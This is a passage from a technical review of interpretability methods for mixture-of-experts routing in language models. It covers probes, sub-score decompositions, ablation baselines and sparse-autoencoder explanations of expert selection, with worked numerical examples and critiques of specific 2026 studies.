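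*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control that would transfer well to routing. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will work when patched into another run. Success depends partly on a state's position in the reasoning, so one of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than their controls. A routing study could similarly shuffle the expert labels among occurrences of the same token. A probe that beats this control has found information about context that correlates with expert selection.

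Selectivity still concerns only what a probe can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. The value $b$ in the maths and recipes example would have high selectivity because it encodes the topic perfectly, but the router would still not use it.

### Removing the information a probe finds

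In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the information it encodes. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it relied on from the hidden state. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then gave the edited state to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how the predictions changed. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

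| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property reduced the model's accuracy. A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy. Part of speech was easy to find, and removing it did. The effect depends somewhat on the task, since removing phrase boundaries slightly reduced accuracy when BERT had to predict masked words, as it does in training.

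Later work found the same separation in larger language models. In one experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer from the final hidden state in 74% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness and found that the features best aligned with its weight direction need not be those that affect the model's behaviour.

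Deleting the entire blind part of $x$ does not change which experts the router selects at that layer, and no experiment is needed to show this. A probe can still predict 67% of the top experts from that part.

Researchers could test the claim about language the same way, by finding the directions within the visible part that predict language, removing them, and calculating from the router's weights how many selections change. The random control is essential here because the visible part is so small. When Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase information about grammatical dependency, removing that many random ones did almost as much damage. If a router has only 64 visible dimensions, removing 30 of them would change many selections whatever they encoded.

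## Dividing a router score among earlier parts of the model

Probes can show that earlier layers predict a router's choice, but they can't measure how much each layer contributed to it. Ye and colleagues' claim that experts prepare the next choice was about one term in the next router's scores, the experts' output multiplied by that router's matrix. Anyone with the model can calculate that term directly, without a probe. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated it for every earlier layer in four models, along with the matching terms for attention and the token embedding.

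### Splitting one score into sub-scores

When the hidden state $h$ reaches the router of layer $\ell$, it is the sum of the token's embedding $e$, the attention outputs $a_c$ so far and the outputs $y_c$ of earlier mixture-of-experts layers. Normalisation divides this sum by its root mean square, $\rho$, and multiplies it by the learned scale $\gamma$. If we keep $\rho$ at the value it had in the actual run, the score of expert $i$ splits into

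$$s_i = \frac{w_i \cdot (\gamma \odot e)}{\rho} + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell} \frac{w_i \cdot (\gamma \odot a_c)}{\rho} + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell-1} \frac{w_i \cdot (\gamma \odot y_c)}{\rho}$$

Each term is a sub-score, and the sub-scores add up exactly to the score. We can divide them further because an attention output is a sum over attention heads, and each head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to. A mixture-of-experts output is likewise a sum over the selected experts.

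In the first section's example, an earlier layer wrote (2, 0) and everything else summed to (−1, 7), which gave $h = (1, 7)$ and $\rho = 5$. The scores divide as follows:

| Expert | Router row | Sub-score from the earlier layer | Sub-score from everything else | Router score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
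| 4 | (0, −1) | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

To measure the influence of a component $c$ on a router, Li, Zhang and colleagues take the variance of its sub-scores across the $N$ experts:

$$V_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i^{(c)} - \bar{s}^{(c)}\right)^2$$

They reason that a component with the same sub-score for every expert, such as (3, 3, 3), can't affect the experts' ranking, and the variance of its sub-scores is zero. Doubling the component's output quadruples the variance. They also prove that the variance can't exceed a constant times the squared length of the output. A component therefore needs a long output to have a very high variance, though a long output doesn't guarantee a high variance.

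### Which components have the highest variance

The four models were OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran them on passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and kept only the first 32 tokens of each passage. They used 1,000 passages for the token embeddings and 5,000 for the attention and expert outputs. Their main results average over all tokens except the first, which behaved very differently.

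The variance of token embeddings was high in the first two layers and fell rapidly after that. But Hayashi and colleagues found that the token's identity affects selection at every depth. Early attention layers and experts process the embedding and write their own outputs, and the decomposition attributes any influence that reaches later routers this way to those layers and experts, not to the embedding.

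Attention outputs mattered most in the first few layers, usually to the router in the same layer or a nearby one. From about the fifth layer on, earlier mixture-of-experts outputs usually had a higher variance than attention outputs. The pattern in OLMoE was similar on mathematical problems, and it persisted when Li, Zhang and colleagues changed the number of selected experts from 8 to 4, 16 or all 64.

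The decomposition can also trace a sub-score back to a word. In one task, OLMoE had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The attention heads that copy the correct name, Mary, had unusually high variance at the last router, and this variance came from their attention to that name. Attention can therefore matter for particular prompts even if its average variance is low.

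Li, Zhang and colleagues number layers and experts from zero, so their "layer 1" is the second layer. A few experts stood out. In OLMoE, the variance from expert 9 of layer 1 and expert 14 of layer 4 peaked around layer 6 and again near layer 10, while the variance from expert 30 of layer 2 kept growing until the last layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 of layer 2 had the most influence on all later routers by this measure.

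Some of these are "super experts", rare experts with extremely large outputs. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts, and all three have high variance. Mixtral has one, whose largest output value is 5,600, compared with 302 for the next expert. Yet its variance at the next router was the lowest of the eight experts in its layer. This may be because super experts respond most strongly to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention almost regardless of the text. The first token is typically an attention sink, and the main averages exclude it.

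### What variance misses

If we subtract the earlier layer's sub-scores in the table above, as in the first section, expert 3 replaces expert 2. If we subtract the sub-scores for everything else instead, the model still selects experts 1 and 2. Judged by variance, though, everything else would be about seven times as influential, since its variance is 1.38 and the earlier layer's is 0.20. More than 70% of that 1.38 comes from expert 4, which was never close to selection.

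This problem is larger in real models. In OLMoE, 56 of the 64 sub-scores used to compute the variance belong to experts the token doesn't use. A component that lowers the scores of the 30 lowest-scoring experts by different amounts has a high variance but doesn't affect which experts are chosen.

The selection margin, which in the example is the 0.4 by which expert 1 leads expert 3, is a better target. The earlier layer contributes 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8 to this lead and everything else contributes 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the earlier layer put expert 1 ahead. Such contributions always add up to the margin. One still has to recalculate the whole ranking to see what removing a component does. Here, removing the earlier layer's contribution makes expert 2 drop out, although the margin compares experts 1 and 3. For routers without a bias, the bound from Labzin and colleagues gives a quick check. If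 every sub-score differs from the component's average by less than half the margin, subtracting the component can't change the selected set.

Variance also ignores cancellation. Suppose one component gives three experts the sub-scores (2, 0, 0) and another gives them (−2, 0, 0). Each has a variance of 0.89, which would mark both as influential. Removing either one alone moves the first expert's score by 2, but removing both changes nothing. Variances of separate components add up only if their sub-scores are uncorrelated:

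$$\operatorname{Var}(A + B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)$$

Here the covariance is −0.89, so the total is zero. A possible remedy is to use the covariance of each component's sub-scores with the final scores. These covariances sum to the variance of the final scores. In the example, the two components' shares would cancel. However, experts far from the margin would still contribute to the covariances.

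No one seems to have measured how much router sub-scores cancel, but a model's next-token scores are sums of the same kind. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) divided these scores among individual feed-forward units and attention channels in eighteen models without routed experts. The contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. A prediction seemed to depend on 3,000 to 200,000 components when Oskin ranked them by the absolute size of their contributions, but a few dozen were enough when he measured those contributions relative to the net.

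Li, Zhang and colleagues also treat a positive sub-score as promoting an expert and a negative one as inhibiting it. They report that attention outputs promote experts mainly in nearby layers but inhibit them over longer distances. However, a component with the sub-scores (−1, −1, −3) helps the first two experts against the third, even though all three values are negative. If the router's rows shared a large common part, many components would appear to promote or inhibit every expert at once. Subtracting the component's average sub-score across experts first would fix this. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) takes the same step for next-token scores.

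### Expert 9 in OLMoE

To check that a high variance corresponds to a real influence on selection, Li, Zhang and colleagues set the sub-scores from each of the 64 experts in OLMoE's layer 1 to zero, one expert at a time. They then measured how far the originally selected experts moved in the rankings at layers 5, 10 and 15:

$$\text{AARV} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} \left|\text{rank}_{\text{before}}(i) - \text{rank}_{\text{after}}(i)\right|$$

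At layers 5, 10 and 15, expert 9 had by far the largest effect on the ranking, while the others barely shifted it. Across the 64 experts, the rank correlation between variance and average absolute ranking variation (AARV) was 0.595, 0.708 and 0.580 at those layers, respectively.

This is better evidence than variance alone, because it concerns the selected experts. But AARV also counts changes of order within the selected set. When $k = 2$ and the two selected experts swap places, AARV is 1 even though the same experts run. With OLMoE's eight selected experts, only a value above 4 guarantees that at least one has dropped out. The share of selected experts replaced would be easier to interpret.

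The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because variance and AARV are calculated from the same sub-scores and some agreement is inevitable. If the averages include tokens that didn't select the expert, frequent use would also raise both measures. Correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 therefore suggest that variance is a rough guide to changes in rank.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also examined how expert 9 of layer 1 relates to expert 14 of layer 4. Both layers had unusually high variance at many later routers. In one version of the experiment, they set expert 9's sub-scores to zero but kept the original outputs of the mixture-of-experts layers. In the other, they replaced expert 9's output with zeros. For comparison, they did the same with expert 18 of layer 1, which had the layer's second-highest variance at layer 10.

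| Expert set to zero | Original layer outputs kept | Expert's output replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 9, layer 1 | Layer 1's high variance disappears | High variance of layers 1 and 4 disappears |
| Expert 14, layer 4 | Layer 4's high variance disappears | Layer 4's disappears, layer 1's becomes faint |
| Expert 18, layer 1 | Both remain | Both remain |

The middle column shows that one expert accounted for most of each layer's variance. The right-hand column shows that expert 14's contribution depends on expert 9. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that expert 9 "activates" expert 14 and that both must be present to influence later routing strongly. But a variance can't show whether the model stopped selecting expert 14 or still selected it and got a much smaller output. Counting how often the model selects expert 14 with and without expert 9 would distinguish these two cases.

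### Do the two experts cancel each other?

Oddly, removing expert 14 from layer 4 weakens the variance from layer 1. Layer 1 runs before layer 4, so its output is unchanged. The later routers' weights are also unchanged, so only the divisor $\rho$ in the sub-score formula can have changed, and it must have grown. Li, Zhang and colleagues mention layer 5's attention and the normalisation after it as possible explanations, but attention could matter only by changing $\rho$.

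Removing a vector from a sum makes the sum longer only if the vector pointed against the rest. So expert 14 probably writes in roughly the opposite direction to what is already in the hidden state, unless removing it caused later layers to write something very large. Its variance follows a similar course to expert 9's from layer 5 onwards, so it plausibly cancels much of what expert 9 wrote.

Suppose an early expert writes (50, 0), a later one writes (−50, 0), and everything else sums to (1, 7). The final hidden state is still (1, 7) and $\rho$ is still 5. With the four router rows from before, the early expert's sub-scores are 10, 20, −10 and 0, with a variance of 125. The later expert's sub-scores are the negatives of these, with the same variance. If we remove the later expert, the hidden state becomes (51, 7) and $\rho$ rises to 36.4. The variance of the early expert's sub-scores then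 falls to about 2.4, although its output hasn't changed.

If we instead subtract only the early expert's sub-scores, the four scores become −8.4, −18.2, 11.2 and −1.4, and both selected experts change. The early expert would therefore dominate a test like the one with AARV, even though subtracting both experts' sub-scores leaves the selection unchanged.

This kind of cancellation occurs in language models. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which later components clear directions that an earlier attention head wrote to. Further measurements are needed to tell whether cancellation explains expert 9. If it does, the two experts' sub-scores should be strongly negatively correlated across the experts of a later layer, and removing both should change the ranking much less than removing expert 9 alone.

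### Subtracting a sub-score and rerunning the model

Subtracting a sub-score measures a direct effect, because every later component keeps its output from the original run. AARV also seems to measure a direct effect, because its definition subtracts sub-scores from finished totals with no mention of rerunning the layers in between.

If one removes component $c$ and reruns the model, the other components' outputs and the divisor can change. Writing $\tilde{s}$ for values in the rerun, the total effect on expert $i$'s score is

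$$\tilde{s}_i - s_i = -s_i^{(c)} + \sum_{c' \neq c}\left(\tilde{s}_i^{(c')} - s_i^{(c')}\right)$$

The first term is the direct effect of the removal, and the sum contains all the indirect changes. In the first section's example, the two cancelled because a later layer replaced the missing contribution.

For next-token scores, researchers have measured the corresponding sum and found that later components often compensate when an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) subtracts the removed attention head's direct effect from the total change and calls the difference self-repair. It found incomplete and noisy self-repair in several models.

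In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent repair is already happening before anything is removed. They tested how four models without routed experts judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions. The contributions of 68 changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Many of these later components already opposed the answer in the unmodified model, and removing the signal reduced their opposition.

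If routing works similarly, these opposing components should already be visible as sub-scores of opposite sign, a difference that variance can't show. The proportional relationship may not carry over, though, because a gradual change in an early expert's output can push an intermediate router past the margin at which it switches to a different expert, which writes a different vector.

Indirect effects can also make a component more important than its sub-scores suggest. This may be common for attention, because experts process the information that attention brings in from other tokens and write the result into the residual stream. The decomposition attributes that result to the experts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, suppressed a single attention head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE, and the average router probability of the top four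 experts fell by 54%. That is a large effect for one head, but they don't report the effect of suppressing other heads for comparison. The router may also have selected the same four experts, since their probabilities can fall and still be the highest.

### What to put in place of a removed component

Li, Zhang and colleagues replace a component's output with zero in all of these tests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The usual alternatives are the component's average output over a set of texts or its output on a different text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists further variants, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes a method that picks the constant that gives the lowest loss.

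Whether a component appears to determine the router's choice can depend on whether its contribution is replaced with zero or with its average. Suppose a router selects one of two experts, A or B, and a component adds 5.2 to A's score for one token and 4.8 for another. Everything else gives A −3 and B 1 on both tokens, so A wins both times. If the component's contribution is replaced with zero, A scores −3 and B wins on both tokens, but if it is replaced with its average of 5, A scores 2 and still wins.

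| Replacement for the component | A's score, token 1 | A's score, token 2 | B's score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1 | A for both |
| Zero | −3 | −3 | 1 | B for both |
| Average of 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A for both |

The component determines both selections when the baseline is zero and affects neither when the baseline is the average. Both results are correct, but for different questions. The component's constant part acts like a balancing bias, so it can't explain why two tokens go to different experts. The average is the better baseline for explaining that difference.

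Replacing a component's value with zero can even strengthen the signal that the replacement is supposed to remove. Ahmad and colleagues measure all replacements on a scale where 1 is the component's own value, −1 is its value on a matching text of the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, the midpoint is 2. Replacing 3 with zero gives −2 on this scale, which is beyond the false statement's value of −1. Replacing 1 with zero gives +2, so the neuron's signal that the false statement is false becomes twice as strong.

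Setting a component to zero can also push later layers into states they never encounter in normal use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason a reduced model needs more of its original components when the removed ones are set to zero than when they are replaced with averages.

Zero is a more natural replacement value for a routed expert's output, because the expert already adds nothing to tokens that don't select it. But in normal use, a token that doesn't select one expert selects another instead. Setting expert 9's output to zero leaves its tokens with only seven active experts in that layer, which never otherwise happens in OLMoE. Using the average output is also ambiguous, because the average can be taken over all tokens or only over those that select the expert. For an expert that processes one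 token in eight, the first average is only an eighth as long as the second.

The choice could matter a great deal for expert 9. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes an expert 9 in OLMoE's layer 1 that is active on the articles "a", "an" and "the". If the two papers number the layers the same way, this is the same expert, and it may write nearly the same vector each time. Replacing its output with the average over those tokens would then barely affect later routing, while setting it to zero would remove the whole vector.

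## Explaining selection with sparse autoencoder features and expert paths

Dividing a router score among components shows which part of the model favoured an expert, but not which property of the token mattered. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides the same hidden state into directions that people can often describe in words, such as "terms for injuries". In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used these directions to write plain-language explanations of when a router selects an expert, and concluded that a typical expert serves many unrelated features. Other researchers prefer to describe routing in terms of fine-grained tasks or a token's path through many layers.

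### Splitting a hidden state into features

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few directions out of a large stock. Its encoder scores every direction, or feature, keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then adds up the chosen directions:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad h = b + \sum_f z_f d_f + \epsilon$$

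Here $z_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon$ is the part of the hidden state that the features do not reproduce. Training makes $\epsilon$ as short as possible on average. Researchers then interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs for four layers of OLMoE, each with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active per token. For five layers of gpt-oss-20b they used public SAEs with 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active. SAEs are trained without the router to reconstruct the whole hidden state, including the router-blind part, so a feature can be meaningful and still have no effect on the router's scores.

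### A feature's effect on a score

If the SAE decomposes the same vector that enters the router's normalisation, each feature has a sub-score for each expert, just as attention outputs and expert outputs do. With the divisor $\rho$ held fixed, it is

$$s_i^{(f)} = z_f \, \frac{w_i \cdot (\gamma \odot d_f)}{\rho}$$

This is the feature's activation times the dot product of its direction with the expert's router row, rescaled by the normalisation.

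In the first section's example, $h = (1, 7)$, $\rho = 5$ and the router selects experts 1 and 2 of four. Suppose an SAE with $b = 0$ has two active features for $h$. Feature A has direction (0, 1) and activation 5, and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2. Together they reconstruct $h$ as (1.2, 6.6), which leaves an error of (−0.2, 0.4).

| Expert | From feature A | From feature B | From the error | Router score | Score without B |
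|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.32 | −0.08 | −1.40 | −1.08 |

Feature A is more active and supplies most of the leading experts' scores, but it adds the same amount to experts 1, 2 and 3, so removing it does not change which experts the router selects. Feature B adds 0.56 − 0.08 = 0.48 to expert 1's lead over expert 3, which is more than the selection margin of 0.4. Without feature B, the router selects experts 3 and 1.

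### How RouterInterp explains an expert

RouterInterp starts by ranking features by their estimated effect on selection. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues define a margin $m_i = s_i - \tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The margin is positive exactly when the router selects expert $i$. They estimate a feature's contribution to it from the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with the hidden state:

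$$c_{if} = z_f \, d_f^\top \nabla_h m_i$$

In the example, feature B's contribution to expert 1's margin is the 0.48 calculated above. The method then averages the positive contributions over tokens routed to the expert and subtracts the same average over tokens that aren't. This favours features that support the expert specifically when the router selects it. Each feature may belong to only one expert, and each expert keeps its 45 highest-ranked features.

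For each of these features, they collect passages in which the feature is active, some where the token goes to the expert and others where it goes elsewhere. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads both sets and writes one description of when the router selects the expert. The contrast should stop Claude from merely describing the feature. Its description for expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b listed injuries ("bruised", "infarct"), code and formal notation, the last pieces of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

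To test a description, they gave it to another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, along with 100 held-out passages. The router had selected the expert for at least one token in 15 of these passages and for none in the other 85. Luna accepted a passage if it judged that any highlighted token matched the description. The explanation score is the F1 of these judgements, which combines precision (the share of accepted passages that are among the 15) with recall (the share of the 15 that Luna accepted). Accepting every passage would score 0.26.

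| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Description from passages where the expert writes most strongly | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Description from passages with the expert's highest gate weights | 0.417 | not given |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The scoring model seems to be a reasonable judge. On 150 examples, it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

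These results show that grouping the evidence by SAE feature gives better descriptions than showing a language model the passages alone, but the descriptions are still rough. One version had a mean F1 of 0.495 and a precision of 0.47, so in more than half of the passages that matched a description, the router never selected the expert.

The test's negative passages are also unusual, because none of their tokens go to the expert. Each expert in these models receives 12.5% of tokens on average, so if passages were 32 tokens long and selections independent, only about 1.4% of passages would have no tokens routed to a given expert. Comparing such passages with the rest shows whether a description can be used to pick out the right kind of text. But the router selects experts for each token, and the comparison doesn't show whether the description predicts which tokens within a passage go to the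 expert.

### Predicting the selection from features

Lasy and colleagues also tested the features without any language model. For each expert, they trained a logistic regression to predict from a token's feature activations whether the router had selected that expert. The average F1 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b was 0.73, which is the figure they highlight. Other layers gave quite different results:

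| Input to the predictor | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| Token and the one before it | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| 128 coordinates of the hidden state | 0.519 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.559 | 0.630 |
| 128 principal components | 0.544 | 0.623 | 0.536 | 0.494 | 0.366 |
| 128 SAE features | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

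At layer 4, the sparse autoencoder features did little better than a pair of tokens, and at layer 16 they did worse than raw coordinates. At layer 11 of OLMoE, they reached 0.740, compared with 0.564 for the token alone.

The F1 of 0.73 comes from a probe, so it doesn't show that the router uses these features. Some of them may lie entirely in router-blind directions. The SAE's advantage over a probe on the full hidden state is that it gives a shorter description, in terms people may be able to read.

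Keeping fewer of each token's active features made prediction worse. At layer 12, F1 was 0.185 with one feature, 0.632 with 32 and 0.730 with all 128. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence that routing depends on several distinct concepts. That is plausible, but an SAE can also spread one concept over many features, in which case including more of them would improve prediction too.

### Approximated and real ablation

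RouterInterp's gradient-based ranking estimates the effect of removing a feature. Lasy and colleagues compared it with two simpler rankings, one based on how much more active a feature is when the router selects the expert and the other on the angle between the feature and the router row. They trained probes on the features each method chose, and the gradient-based ranking's features gave the best predictions at all five layers. They did not remove the features and record which experts the router then selected, so they tested a causal ranking only by how well its features predict selection.

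Experiments on models without routed experts support using gradients here. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed SAE features one at a time in four model-SAE pairs and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Among removals that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and linear probes in only 17% to 35%. In one example, removing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They also prove that observed activations and outputs can't in general determine the effect of an edit, because the edit may move the hidden state in a direction in which the data never varied.

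Gradient estimates can have the right sign but the wrong size. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with the measured effects of replacing individual connections in a model and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the estimates about twice as large as the real effects. For SAE features, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found the estimates generally good but sometimes too small. They improved the estimates by averaging gradients along the path from the original value to the replacement.

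Most of this difficulty disappears for a router without a bias if the SAE decomposes the router's direct input. The scores are then linear apart from a common divisor, so subtracting a feature's contributions gives the exact new ranking. But the SAEs in RouterInterp decompose the residual stream before the layer's attention, while the router receives it afterwards. Removing a feature there can also change what attention adds to the stream. The formula for the direct contribution leaves out this effect, and the features can't include information that attention brings in from other tokens in that layer.

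The approximation also assumes that the expert setting the threshold stays the same. In the example, both selected experts have expert 3 as their rival. Feature B contributes 0.48 to expert 1's margin of 0.4 and 0.72 to expert 2's margin of 0.6, so the approximation predicts that removing it will make both drop out. But the router still has to select two experts, and expert 1 keeps its place because expert 2 falls below it. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Subtracting the feature's contribution from every score and applying top-k selection again avoids it.

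Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters in a similar setting, where the top-k rule selects SAE features instead of experts. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In one pair of SAEs, predictions of the change in features had a median error, relative to the true change, of 0.739 when they kept the old selection and 0.121 when they selected again. Selecting again made predictions of the model's output worse, however, because the SAE's features jumped by more than the model itself changed. A router's top-k rule is part of the model, so a switch of experts does change which networks run.

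### What reconstruction error can hide

The error $\epsilon$ also contributes to the router scores, but no feature description covers it. In the example, it adds 0.08 more to expert 3's score than to expert 1's. That is too little to determine the selection when the margin is 0.4, but it could do so for a token with a margin of 0.05.

Researchers usually report SAE quality as the fraction of variance that the features leave unexplained. In OLMoE this fraction rose from 0.7% at layer 3 to 21.8% at layer 15. In gpt-oss-20b, with 128 active features, it peaked at 19.1% at layer 16, which was also where the features predicted expert selection worst. Lasy and colleagues suggest that poor reconstruction may be what limits prediction.

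Even a small reconstruction error could be serious, because the router uses at most 32 of gpt-oss-20b's 2,880 dimensions. If those dimensions held less than 19.1% of the variance at layer 16, an SAE could miss them entirely and still achieve the reported quality. The SAE surely doesn't miss them entirely, since its features predict selection to some extent, but the overall figure can't rule out large errors in the dimensions that affect routing. A better test would replace the hidden state with its reconstruction, run the rest of the layer, and count how often the router selects the same experts.

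### Are an expert's features unrelated?

Lasy and colleagues contrast two hypotheses. In one, each expert handles a coherent domain, such as medicine. In the other, which they call the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, each expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics.

To decide between them, they took the 20 highest-ranked features for each expert, generated a short description of each feature, and grouped the descriptions by similarity into about 50 clusters. One expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. They argue that a single coherent domain would give one cluster and 20 separate topics up to 20. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters would give

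$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The features are therefore more alike than a random selection, but far too varied for one narrow topic.

Expecting an expert's features to fall in one cluster is too strict a test of the domain hypothesis. With about 50 clusters, a broad domain like medicine could easily span several, such as anatomy, diseases and procedures. The rule that each feature belongs to only one expert could also make an expert's list more varied. If three experts respond to the same maths features, each keeps only some of them and fills its list with weaker features that may be unrelated. Repeating the count without this rule and measuring how far apart an expert's clusters are would make the test more convincing.

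The count also weights every listed feature equally, whether it is active on one token in ten or one in a million, so an expert could have 11 clusters on its list while most of its tokens come from one or two. Still, the pattern fits the near absence of subject preferences in most corpus counts, and Lasy and colleagues found the same in gpt-oss-20b across 16 kinds of text.

They offer two reasons why training might produce such collections. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's parameters with little interference. And if balancing over small batches makes routers ignore topic, as Wang and colleagues also suggest, each expert will receive tokens from many topics. Neither mechanism has been tested in these models.

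### Experts as fine-grained tasks

*The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, argues that people can understand individual experts. It describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens. For instance, one OLMoE expert at layer 1 is active on "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes word pieces that could continue a chemical name.

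Herbst and colleagues choose their examples by how much an expert adds to the residual stream, because the router may select an expert that outputs almost nothing. They measure this as $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, the gate weight times the length of the expert's output. A language model writes a one-sentence label for each expert based on its 20 strongest passages and the tokens that its output promotes. Another model then tries to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were. Most experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B scored above 0.8.

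In Lasy and colleagues' own evaluation, this method scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where 19% of experts scored exactly zero. Much of the drop could come from the different proportion of positive passages. Suppose a label correctly accepts 80% of positive passages and wrongly accepts 20% of negative ones. Its F1 is 0.80 with 10 passages of each kind, but 0.55 with 15 positive and 85 negative. RouterInterp's precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64 would correspond to an F1 of roughly 0.72 on a balanced set. Lasy and colleagues' scoring model also applied stricter criteria, and they say the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

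RouterInterp's higher scores within the same evaluation are more informative, but they concern only selection. If the router sends an expert 1,000 tokens and the expert writes strongly on only 50 of them, all closing brackets, the label "closes LaTeX brackets" would correctly describe the expert's main effect but fail to predict most of its selections. The two methods can therefore label the same expert differently without either being wrong.

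Herbst and colleagues also tested whether their labels predict an expert's effect on new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they used the label to write 20 sentences, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The expert was usually among the top eight in its layer by direct contribution to the target's score. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on sentences written for other experts.

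The 80% is weaker evidence than it looks. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert goes unselected on 87.5% of tokens anyway. Any selected expert also ranks in the top eight, because only the eight selected experts contribute anything. The stronger finding is that the router consistently selected the expert on sentences written for its label. This is evidence about selection, and it suggests that labels based on an expert's output capture some of what leads the router to select it. The test did not remove the expert, so it measured the expert's direct contribution and not its total effect on the prediction.

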